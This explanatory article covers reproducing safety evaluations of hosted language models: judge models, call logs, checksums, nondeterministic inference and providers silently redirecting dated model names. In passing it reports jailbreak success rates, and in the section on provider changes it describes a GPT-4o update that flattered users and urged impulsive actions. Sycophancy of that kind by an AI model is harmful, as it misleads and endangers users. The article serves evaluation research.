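# Reproducing safety evaluations of hosted AI models: provenance logs, checksums and snapshot dates

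## What is there to reproduce when the model runs on someone else's servers?

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how the model responds when a user asks for something harmful, such as working malware or help with a poison. Evaluators usually condense the results into a headline number, the single figure that a report leads with and other people quote. For example, NIST, the US government's standards institute, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's refusals), compared with 8% for US reference models.

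Many of the models that people want tested run on a provider's own servers. Evaluators reach these hosted models over a network and cannot inspect their weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or their settings. The provider can change or withdraw a model after a result comes out. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that commercial models made up 77.7% of the language-model citations in its corpus, and that peer review and publication alone may use up a substantial part of a commercial model's supported life.

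In most experimental science, reproducing a result means running the experiment again on equivalent apparatus. The company hosting an AI model may have changed it since the original evaluation, so reproducing the result depends heavily on what the evaluator saved.

### From prompt set to headline number

In an invented example, an evaluator sends a set of 500 harmful requests to a hosted model, once each. A second hosted model labels each response harmful or not harmful. It labels 60 of them harmful, so the reported rate of harmful responses is 60/500, or 12.0%.

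This design is common. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report that commonly used datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety, security and privacy tests, also collects one response per prompt and uses another model to score many of its tests.

The evaluator measures the behaviour of the target model, and the judge model does the labelling. The harness is the software that connects them. It builds each prompt, calls the target model, runs any tools the test involves and scores the responses. Inspect, a harness from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), logs every sample's input, output and score, along with the aggregate results.

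The harness sends each request to an endpoint, meaning a network address plus a model name. That name can be an alias, which the provider is free to point at newer versions. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) used data collected in July 2026, when the alias deepseek-chat led to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gemini-flash-latest led to gemini-3.5-flash. A reader could not work out either version from the alias alone. The name can instead be a dated snapshot, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, which includes a date or version and which the provider offers as fixed. The response often includes its own model name, the served-model string, which may differ from the name in the request.

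A well-designed harness saves each request and its response, with identifiers and times, as a call record. The 500-request example produces 1,000 call records if no call fails, because the harness makes a second call to send each response to the judge.

The 12.0% depends on the judge as well as the target model. Beyer and colleagues compared the verdicts of two common judge models on 5,269,564 generations and found biases of up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across target models. So 12.0% describes the target model as scored by one judge under one set of instructions, and a different judge could have produced a noticeably different figure from the same 500 responses.

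### Which parts the evaluator holds

| Part | In the invented example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | 500 harmful requests | Evaluator |
| Harness and requested settings | Code that makes 1,000 calls | Evaluator |
| Target model | A hosted model behind an endpoint | Provider |
| Responses | 500 texts | Evaluator, once it has saved them |
| Judge instructions | The wording that defines "harmful" | Evaluator |
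| Judge model | A second hosted model | Provider, possibly a different one |
| Headline number | 60/500 = 12.0% | Evaluator |

The two provider rows cover more than model weights. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list what a public model name can cover: weights, system prompts (standing instructions given to the model before the user's text), retrieval components, misuse classifiers, inference settings, serving software, hardware and routing. Providers update these on their own schedules, often without changing the name. Evaluators know which settings they requested but can't see how the servers handled the request.

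Settings of this kind can change a safety result substantially. Beyer and colleagues ran an automated jailbreaking attack on Llama-3.1-8B under several configurations that a competent researcher might choose. With a system prompt, the attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, depending on details such as numerical precision and the conversation template. Without one, the rate was 47%. Because they ran the model on their own machines, they could see which configuration produced each rate. Someone testing a hosted model may not learn that comparable settings exist or that they have recently changed.

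Downloadable weights remove much of this problem. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, queried OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. It downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. A second team can download the same files and compute a checksum of each one, a short value, usually produced by the SHA-256 algorithm, that will almost certainly change if the file does. If the checksums match those the first team recorded, both teams have the same weights, which outsiders can't confirm this way for a hosted model.

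An evaluator who has a model's weights still has to choose how to run it. CAISI served a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to rule out configuration errors. It also cautioned that tests on hosted copies of the same models might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. For the closed models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CAISI ran capability tests on versions with system-level safeguards switched off and safeguard tests on versions with them switched on. A reader therefore can't tell from the name "GPT-5.5" alone which version a figure describes.

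Ristea and Mavroudis formalize this difficulty. An identifier *i*, such as a model name, leads to a system configuration *r(i; c)* that can depend on *c*, the circumstances of the request (its time, user, region and so on). The identifier is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if *r(i; c)* is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. A claim about the system is "bound" if its identifier leads to a configuration at all and is stable over the circumstances in which people mean to use the claim. The checksum of a weight file comes close to meeting these conditions by construction, at least for the weights. For a hosted model, the evaluator has only the provider's assurance that they are met. An unbound claim can still be true of the system that the evaluator tested, but later readers have no reliable way to find that system again.

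### Replay, re-scoring and new runs

The established terms fit hosted models badly. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), following a framework by Dreber and Johannesson, uses "reproducibility" for tests on the original data and "replicability" for similar methods applied to new data. The Association for Computing Machinery instead distinguishes the terms by whether the second team uses the same measuring system. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) adopts the association's definitions but concedes that repeating a study of a commercial model satisfies neither, because the model may have changed and the published materials are often incomplete. It is clearer to say what the checker does, and there are three possibilities.

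**Replay** means recomputing the results from frozen outputs, without calling any model. Frozen outputs are responses that the evaluator saved at collection time and has not altered since. In the invented example, a reviewer runs the evaluator's code on the 500 stored responses and their stored verdicts, and checks whether it gives 60 harmful labels and a rate of 12.0%. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* logged every model call in one cache so that anyone can regenerate every reported number without paying for new calls.

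A good deal can go wrong between saved responses and a published conclusion. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited seven claims and assumptions from its own study. Only one remained strongly supported, and the audit found every failure without collecting new data. Replay can't establish that the saved responses are genuine or that the judge was right about them.

**Re-scoring** means applying a judge model or scoring rule again to the frozen outputs, without querying the target model. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how Inspect separates generation from scoring. A user can generate responses without scoring them, or score a finished log with a different judge, and Inspect keeps the old scores next to the new ones by default. If a second judge labels 75 of the 500 responses harmful, the figure rises to 15.0%, and the entire difference comes from the scoring because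 the responses are the same.

*aiXamine* scored its full suite with a second judge and found a correlation of 0.985 between the two sets of service-level scores (a service is its term for a group of related tests). This is good evidence that the choice between those two judges hardly affects how models compare, but weaker evidence about any single percentage, because two judges' scores can correlate almost perfectly even when one judge is consistently harsher.

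Re-scoring needs a working judge, which may itself be hosted. The re-scoring command described in UK AISI's *inspect score* uses the model endpoint recorded in the log unless the user names another. If the provider has retired that judge, the reviewer must use another and cannot test whether the original would repeat its verdicts. The two general-purpose judges in *aiXamine* avoid this problem because their weights are downloadable.

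**A new run** sends the prompts to the endpoint again and collects fresh responses. It is the only check that produces new evidence about the target model. It is also the only one that needs the original endpoint, because the responses under study came from whatever configuration was running there, and nobody outside the provider has a copy. Sending the 500 requests to a different endpoint measures a different system, even if the model names are similar.

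If a new run matches the first, that supports the claim that the behaviour is a repeatable feature of what the endpoint serves and that the original 12.0% was not a sampling fluke. Because a hosted model can answer the same request differently from one call to the next, two runs can match without producing identical text. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) requires only that the new estimate fall within margins set in advance, for instance two standard deviations of the original mean. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the original claim may have been wrong, the second team's method may have differed, or the endpoint may have drifted, meaning that what it returns for the same requests has changed over time.

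Many harnesses save money by caching responses, so a repeated request returns the stored response and never reaches the provider. A researcher who reruns such a harness may mistake a replay for a new run. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports cached rebuilds separately from independent builds that start with an empty cache.

A new run can also become permanently impossible. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication of earlier work on software repair, had to finish every experiment on claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 before the provider's deprecation date. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that ten of the fifteen models named in its study no longer responded to requests on 17 August 2026. The study's 293 saved outputs can still be replayed and re-scored for as long as someone keeps the files.

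### The evaluation artifact

Those files, packaged for someone else to use, are the evaluation artifact. It contains the prompts, responses, code, logs and a manifest, which lists the artifact's files with their checksums. The central part is the provenance log, which consists of the call records and the data, code, settings and steps used to get from them to the headline number. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing how well models forecast events, notes that a matching checksum identifies the files the reader received but does not guarantee that anyone can query the deployed model again in the same state.

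Artifacts differ in which checks they allow. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a study of comparative safety scoring, uses a tool that stores the target and judge model identifiers, provider settings, full transcript, verdict and score for each audit run. These records are enough to regenerate all the reported results. The release for *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, contains 37,660 records with prompts, responses and both raw and normalised judge outputs, plus a manifest of file hashes. The templates and generators that produced the altered versions of the prompts were withheld, so readers can check results from the records but can't rebuild the benchmark independently, a limit stated in the paper.

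Official guidance has started to recommend keeping such records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to keep full logs of both the target model and the judge, with the model version, provider, code version and settings. The document mostly covers capability tests and excludes automated refusal tests, but none of this advice is specific to capability. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidelines in January 2026, described consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

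Reproducibility matters more for safety results than for most others, because people act on them later. CAISI expects evaluation reports to inform procurement and deployment decisions. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who tests and certifies a model before its release, and a regulator who later wants to know whether the model in public use is the one that passed. They also cite an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable and that OpenAI rolled back within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, and researchers who had evaluated it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

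*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) limits a claim based on a model name alone to the endpoint's visible behaviour during the period of observation. Suppose a ministry cites the hypothetical 12.0% eighteen months after publication, when the provider has retired the snapshot. A critic who has the artifact can still recount the labels, read the 60 responses and try a stricter judge on the other 440, but a critic without it has only a percentage and the name of a model snapshot that is no longer available.

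## Why does the same request get a different answer later?

If the evaluator in the invented example sent the same 500 harmful requests to the same endpoint a week later, the judge might label 57 responses harmful instead of 60. The model may be unchanged, since hosted models rarely produce perfectly repeatable text, or the provider may have changed the weights, the system prompt, a filter or a default setting. Variation in an unchanged model appears even between runs on the same afternoon, and most of it averages out over many requests, whereas a change by the provider can shift the average.

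### Sampling and seeds

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick lower-scoring tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

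The randomness comes from a generator that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy sampler that contains no AI model, only four tokens with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Two generators with the same seed pick the same tokens if they make the same number of draws in the same order. So random sampling can repeat exactly, as long as the probabilities, the generator's state and the sampling procedure match.

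Someone calling a hosted model has very little control over this. Some providers accept a seed through their API (the interface through which programs send requests), but *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI promises only "(mostly) consistent output". *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) tested whether output would repeat on a model served by a third party. The researchers re-sent three requests byte for byte, with the same seed and a temperature of 1.0, and the text differed in all four comparable pairs of calls. On servers that the researchers controlled, all 34 calls repeated exactly. Four pairs is a tiny sample, and the researchers couldn't rule out that something between them and the model had dropped the seed without reporting it.

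Setting the temperature to zero helps because it removes random choices, but the same request can still get a different answer later.

### Rounding, batches and near-ties

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) notes that temperature zero "fixes the sampling rule, not the arithmetic". A token's score comes from very long sums. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the terms.

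A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 1.00 plus five copies of 0.004, depending on the order in which it adds them. The true total is 1.02. If the computer starts with 1.00, the first addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00. The same happens with the other four copies, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.020, and adding 1.00 gives 1.02.

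Suppose this total is the score of the token "Sorry" at the start of a response, and the token "Sure" has a score of 1.01. Greedy decoding picks "Sure" if the total is 1.00 and "Sorry" if it is 1.02. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the response can change too, and a rounding error may decide whether the evaluator records a refusal.

Real rounding differences are much smaller than in this toy case, and they change the text only where two tokens are almost equally likely. But a response of several hundred tokens has many chances for this to happen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. A small rounding difference in the early tokens can change the later steps and sometimes the final answer.

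This still doesn't explain why the order of addition would change between two identical requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, challenges the popular explanation that graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. In one of its examples, a short program multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, and the results are identical down to the last bit. Willison (2025), who blogs about software and language models, found the argument convincing. He quotes its observation that a typical pass through a language model usually contains no "atomic add", the operation in which finishing order would matter.

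The company attributes this to server load. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how many requests are arriving. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that when the batch size changes, the GPU programs split their long sums into different blocks, which changes the order of addition. The text an evaluator receives can therefore depend on how many requests other customers are sending at that moment, and the evaluator can neither see nor choose the batch size.

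Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the operations that contain long sums, which are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones). The new versions add in the same order whatever the batch size. The company showed them running the model Qwen3-8B deterministically on vLLM, a widely used serving program. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 runs produced 80 different completions with the standard software and only one with the new operations. The same forum discussion also reports that the deterministic version was slower, taking 42 seconds for a task that took 26 seconds on the standard software. LMSYS has since built the approach into SGLang, another serving program.

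Whoever runs the servers has to install and pay for this fix. An evaluator with downloaded weights can do that, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider. The fix also addresses only batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number of GPUs and the GPU version can change responses too, so a provider that spreads requests over machines that differ in these ways has another source of variation.

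Routing can also send requests to different companies. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie classified sentences from British manifestos using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests for a model to various hosting providers. They show that using open weights and a temperature of zero, as social scientists are often advised to do, is not enough to make such classifications reproducible when requests go through a routing service.

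Running a model on one's own machine doesn't guarantee identical results either. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* reports three runs of one test of a small Gemma model on the researchers' own GPU, with 41 samples and every setting held constant. One or two answers changed each time, and the score (macro F1, a measure of classification accuracy) ranged from 0.3553 to 0.3584. The change in score was small, but with 41 samples, a single changed answer is 2.4% of the data.

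### How often hosted models repeat themselves

In *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a 2026 preprint, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues report 4,104 controlled runs across eight models and five API providers. At temperature zero with fixed seeds, models reached through an API reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run on local machines.

The study used 30 abstracts of well-known machine-learning papers, but most models received only ten. The two main tasks were to summarise an abstract in exactly three sentences and to extract five facts from it in a fixed format. The basic test sent each request five times. Other tests added follow-up instructions or a background passage for the model to use.

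Rover and colleagues don't make it clear enough what counted as a repeat. They define the exact match rate as the share of abstracts for which all five responses are identical, comparing the unedited text. Under that definition a single abstract can only score 0 or 1, but their supplement lists two abstracts with a score of 0.644. That number is 29/45, the share of matching pairs among ten responses when eight are identical to one another and the other two are identical to each other. The experiment ran each abstract ten times, so the published rates are probably shares of matching pairs. This matters to anyone comparing other results with those rates, because if four of five responses agree and the fifth differs, six of the ten pairs match and the rate is 60%, whereas under the stated definition it is zero.

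The 22.1% also averages over very different systems. DeepSeek Chat reached 80% on the extraction task. Perplexity Sonar reached only 1% to 10%, but it searches the web before answering, so different search results, rather than rounding, may have changed its answers. Not all of the "fixed seeds" runs had a fixed seed, either. Anthropic's API doesn't accept one, and the requests to DeepSeek and Perplexity didn't include one. For GPT-4, the researchers ran out of quota after eight fixed-seed summaries, and their list of completed runs shows no fixed-seed extractions, so its results presumably come mostly from runs with varying seeds. I expect these gaps to matter less than the web search, because a seed shouldn't affect the choice of token at temperature zero.

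The larger difficulty is that the local models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so the gap could have come from model size rather than hosting. To separate the two, Rover and colleagues ran the same LLaMA 3 8B weights locally and through the hosting company Together AI. They concluded that the complexity of production infrastructure causes the gap, rather than cloud hosting itself.

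The responses mostly kept their meaning even when the wording changed. One model produced no exact matches across 50 runs, yet the responses in the study scored above 0.97 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning on which identical texts score 1. This is fairly reassuring for safety evaluations, because the judge gives two differently worded refusals the same label. But the study's task was to summarise a paper on image recognition, which never brings a model close to refusing. Harmful requests sometimes do, and then changing one early token can reverse the label.

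### When the provider changes the system

The best-known early evidence of provider changes comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included mathematics, coding and sensitive questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. An evaluator could therefore have reported a lower rate of harmful responses in June than in March using the same prompts.

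Ordinary variation is far too small to explain a fall of 33 percentage points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version the same questions again, and got different answers 2.8% of the time in one measurement and 7.0% in another. It also reports that Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

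In these cases outsiders inferred a change from the model's behaviour, but OpenAI has itself described the April 2025 GPT-4o update that Ristea and Mavroudis cite. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out new weights in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic enough to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours. A tester who collected half of a sample on Friday and the other half on Tuesday would have mixed results from at least two systems under one name.

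OpenAI traces the behaviour to the model's training. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests before launch and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't proactively announce it, although it has since promised to announce even subtle ones. It had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch the previous May. OpenAI's account covers the consumer product but not what developers received through the API.

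Some providers also acknowledge changes that leave the weights unchanged. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) reviewed the public documentation of six AI companies and found two examples. OpenAI states that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. The filter is a particular problem for safety evaluators because it can change how often harmful requests succeed.

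### One dated model, a year apart

Facchini's main experiment is one of the few to query the same dated snapshot a year apart. It's a fairness audit, but the design would also suit tests with harmful requests. Playing a venture capitalist, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 read a short pitch for a language-learning tool and decided whether to invest and how many euros. The founder's name and university varied, but the pitch stayed the same.

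Facchini combined 36 names, chosen to suggest a gender and one of six origins, with six universities, three of them elite. This gave 216 founder profiles, and Facchini sent each one 25 times per wave, for 5,400 calls. The first wave ran on 14 September 2025 and the second on 14 September 2026, both with a temperature of 0.7 and no system prompt. The complete prompt files were byte-identical in both waves, and Facchini published their SHA-256 checksum, so a change in wording can't explain a change in the answers.

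Facchini measured nine effects: one for elite education, one for gender, five for origin and two for the country of the university. A joint test found that the nine effects differed between the waves (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, differences at least this large would turn up about once in 200 comparisons.

The largest effect in both waves was the premium for elite education. Its Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and the gap itself shrank from 16,950 to 12,966 euros. The premium for French over white American names fell from 0.30 to zero.

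The strength of the evidence for any one of these changes depends on what counts as an independent observation. If every call counts separately, the fall in the education premium is statistically significant (p = 0.029 after correcting for nine tests), and so is the change for French names (p < 0.001). But the 5,400 calls share only 36 names, and the model may react to a particular name for reasons unrelated to its origin. Facchini's stricter analysis groups the calls by name to test whether the result would extend to other names. In that analysis, the corrected p-values are 0.585 for education and 0.131 for French names, and none of the nine effects is statistically significant on its own. The study therefore gives good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but only weak evidence about which part of it changed.

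An evaluator who is only checking whether an endpoint still gives the same results on a fixed prompt set needs the stricter analysis less, because only the names in those prompts matter. But counting calls separately still assumes that they are independent in every other respect, and the third wave gives some reason to doubt that.

Facchini ran the third wave on 18 October 2026, five weeks after the second, to see how much results move over a short period. It included gpt-4.1 and four newer models whose names still led to the same model as in September, as far as anyone outside could tell. (A sixth model dropped out of the comparison because Google had redirected its name to a newer version.)

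| Requested model | Education effect (*d*), 14 September | Education effect (*d*), 18 October | Corrected p-value for the change, grouped by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| mistral-large-2512 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| claude-fable-5-1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.009 |

The p-values refer to the change in the gap measured in euros. The results for gpt-4.1 barely changed in five weeks, which makes the change over the preceding year seem more likely to be real. For four of the nine effects, including education and French names, the one-year change was at least four times the five-week change. For the effects of gender and of Latinx and Kurdish names, the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.8, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the one-year changes. These ratios are rough because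 a single repeat can't show how much the five-week change usually varies. The ratio for education is 10.2 only because its five-week change was so small, about 0.01.

Claude Fable 5.1's education effect rose significantly in five weeks, even on the stricter analysis, while the served-model string stayed the same. The share of its responses that awarded exactly 420,000 euros rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. In the October run, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the other twenty took 18, so something about the service may have changed partway through. If so, calls from the same part of the run are more alike than the simple analysis assumes. Facchini doesn't claim to know whether the rise in the education effect was a lasting change or noise.

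The education effect for gpt-5.6-sol halved over five weeks, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the single-day September run. Facchini therefore interprets the later drop as instability in that model rather than drift. Without the comparison within that run, the drop would have looked like a clear change over time.

The one-year result has two weaknesses. In 2025 the software didn't save the served-model string, and OpenAI's usage history no longer reaches back that far, so the collection code is the only evidence that gpt-4.1 answered. Facchini also chose the hypotheses after collecting the first two waves, and describes the analysis as a check of whether the data fit the theory rather than a confirmatory test.

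Even with complete records, the responses couldn't show what caused the change. OpenAI may have served the same weights differently, or it may have put other weights behind the same name. Its statement about infrastructure changes makes the first explanation plausible, but Facchini found no document that dates such a change to the period between the two waves. The two causes of variation can also overlap. If a provider moves a model to a new type of GPU, the weights stay the same but the arithmetic changes for every later request, so rounding differences become part of a lasting change. Facchini therefore claims only that the responses returned under the model name had changed.

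## What does a model's snapshot date fix, and what does it leave open?

Facchini could repeat the venture-capital test a year later only because OpenAI still accepted requests for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. A date like the one in that name may not be enough to identify exactly which model an evaluator tested. It is one of four dates that matter to a result, and evaluators often confuse them in their reports.

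### Four dates

The date in the name is a label the provider chose. The release date is the first day customers could send requests to that name. The run dates are the times of the evaluator's first and last calls, and the publication date is when the report came out.

A model's release date can differ from the date in its name. Google (2026) lists 4 April 2025 as the release date of gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 in its Gemini API changelog. It had released an experimental version with the same date in its name, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, on 25 March.

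Providers also write these dates differently. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 has the year, month and day, but mistral-large-2512 has only the year and month, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 only the month and day. Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 on 6 May 2025 and gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05 on 5 June, so a reader used to putting the day first would swap their dates.

Suppose the target model in the invented example was gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. A correct statement of the four dates might look like this:

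> We tested gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 (name date 25 March 2025), which Google released on the Gemini API on 4 April 2025. We made the first call at 09:12 UTC on 28 April 2025 and the last at 11:47 UTC the same day. We published this report on 20 May 2025.

If the evaluator leaves out the run dates, a reader knows only that the calls were made between the release on 4 April and publication on 20 May. Google put a different model behind the name on 6 May, so that reader can't tell which of the two produced the 12.0%.

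Facchini separates the dates in a table that lists each model's release date, the waves in which it was tested and what happened to it afterwards. When the paper was published in November 2026, three of the four models in the September 2025 wave were no longer available through the services Facchini had used, so anyone who mistook the publication date for the test date would not find them there.

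### How a March name came to mean a May model

Willison (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, quotes Google's announcement of the 6 May change. Google told developers that the 03-25 version now pointed to the 05-06 version and that "no action is required" to use the improved model. Willison disliked that a model name with a clear date in it could suddenly lead to a new model.

A developer made the same objection on Google's forum in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* (2025). The developer argued that other developers expect a dated model name to refer to a fixed snapshot, citing the practice of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and that Google should change the model behind a name without notice only if the name contains "latest". The developer asked Google to restore the March model under its own name or, failing that, to promise that dated names would stay fixed.

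In the post, the complainant also conceded that Google's documentation allowed it to change or remove preview and experimental models without notice. Some developers in the thread defended Google on that basis, and one called it unrealistic to expect a preview to behave like a stable release. The complainant replied that Google had pointed undated preview names to different models before but had never, as far as the community knew, done so with a dated one. Even if that's true, it only shows that developers were relying on a custom, because Google had not promised to keep the name fixed.

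A redirect can be worse for evaluators than a withdrawal. One developer in the thread would have preferred the old name to stop working, because an outage is obvious at once but a redirect can take hours to diagnose. Similarly, an evaluation stops when a request fails, but it continues after a redirect and saves another model's responses in the call records.

The thread has two examples of damage to published results. According to the complainant, the maintainers of the coding benchmark Aider found a mistake in their cost figures for the March model but couldn't correct it, because the model's name no longer pointed to it. A later page of *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* describes a chart of how well models recall long works of fiction. On it, the preview names 03-25 and 05-06 had nearly identical scores, while the experimental 03-25 model did much better. The developer who posted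 it concluded that the benchmark had called the 03-25 preview name after the redirect, and so had measured the May model under the March label. Both accounts come from angry customers and deserve some caution, but publishing run dates next to the scores would have made the second easy to check.

A harness that compared the requested model name with the served-model string in the response would have detected this redirect on the first call. One developer posted the data returned for a 03-25 request, and the served-model string was gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06. Another developer in the thread found the same mismatch after spending hours looking for a mistake in their own code.

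The result also depended on which 03-25 name a developer used and where they used it. Google's announcement mentioned "03-25" without distinguishing the preview name from the experimental one. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a developer reported that requests using the experimental name still returned its own served-model string late on 7 May.

The complainant later reported that even the preview name still reached the March model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The complainant's tests used a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, and compared the text, token counts and token probabilities. The 03-25 and 05-06 names produced completely different results. That alone is weak evidence, since hosted models often give different outputs when the same prompt is run again. The stronger evidence is that the preview and experimental 03-25 names reportedly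 gave identical results, which would be very unlikely if they led to different models. If the report is right, the same name led to different models on two Google services at the same time, so an evaluator needs to record the service as well as the name.

On the Gemini API, the changelog gives this history for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25:

| Period in 2025 | Model behind the name |
|---|---|
| 4 April to 6 May | The original 03-25 preview |
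| 6 May to 26 June | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 |
| From 26 June | gemini-2.5-pro, the stable version |

Google later scheduled the name itself for shutdown on 2 December. The 05-06 name also began redirecting to gemini-2.5-pro on 26 June. Google had announced this change three weeks earlier, but one customer noticed only that the responses had become worse and asked on the forum whether Google had silently replaced the model. The reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirmed the redirect and pointed the customer to the changelog.

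### The redirects of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. Neither of the replaced models was a preview, which users might expect to change. Google had released both as generally available, its term for stable versions ready for production use. Requests for gemini-3.7-flash had reached that model for exactly eight weeks before the change.

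The two models aren't interchangeable. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* scores the newer one at 90.8% on Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 81.6% for its predecessor. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the scores are almost the same, at 45.4% and 45.7%. Both are capability benchmarks, so they don't show whether the new model refuses more or fewer harmful requests. An evaluator who tested gemini-3.7-flash in September can't learn that by calling the same name again.

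According to Facchini, Google disclosed this redirect in its documentation but not in the model's responses. Facchini seems to have based this conclusion on the documentation alone, because the October run requested gemini-3.8-flash by name. In May 2025, Google's responses did identify the model that answered. Evaluators should therefore save and check the served-model string, regardless of the provider's documentation.

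In its changelog entry for 9 March 2026, Google says that it has shut down the Gemini 3 Pro Preview model and that the name now points to gemini-3.1-pro-preview, so requests to a model that Google has "shut down" may still succeed. In May 2026, Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to gemini-3.5-flash, and the changelog lists no later switch for that alias. But Google rerouted gemini-3.5-flash itself in October, so a reader can't be sure from the changelog alone which model the alias reached after that.

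### What makes a name stable

The redirected names lack what Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability, which means that everyone who uses a name for a given purpose should reach the same system. On the Gemini API, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 may well have been stable throughout April 2025, but not over the whole of April and May.

The names of hosted models can be compared with those in Git, the software programmers use to track versions of code. An alias is much like a Git branch, a name that is meant to move as the code changes. A dated snapshot is similar to a Git tag, which is meant to stay on one version, although someone with the right access can move or delete it. Git also gives each version an identifier computed from its contents, but customers of a hosted model have no equivalent.

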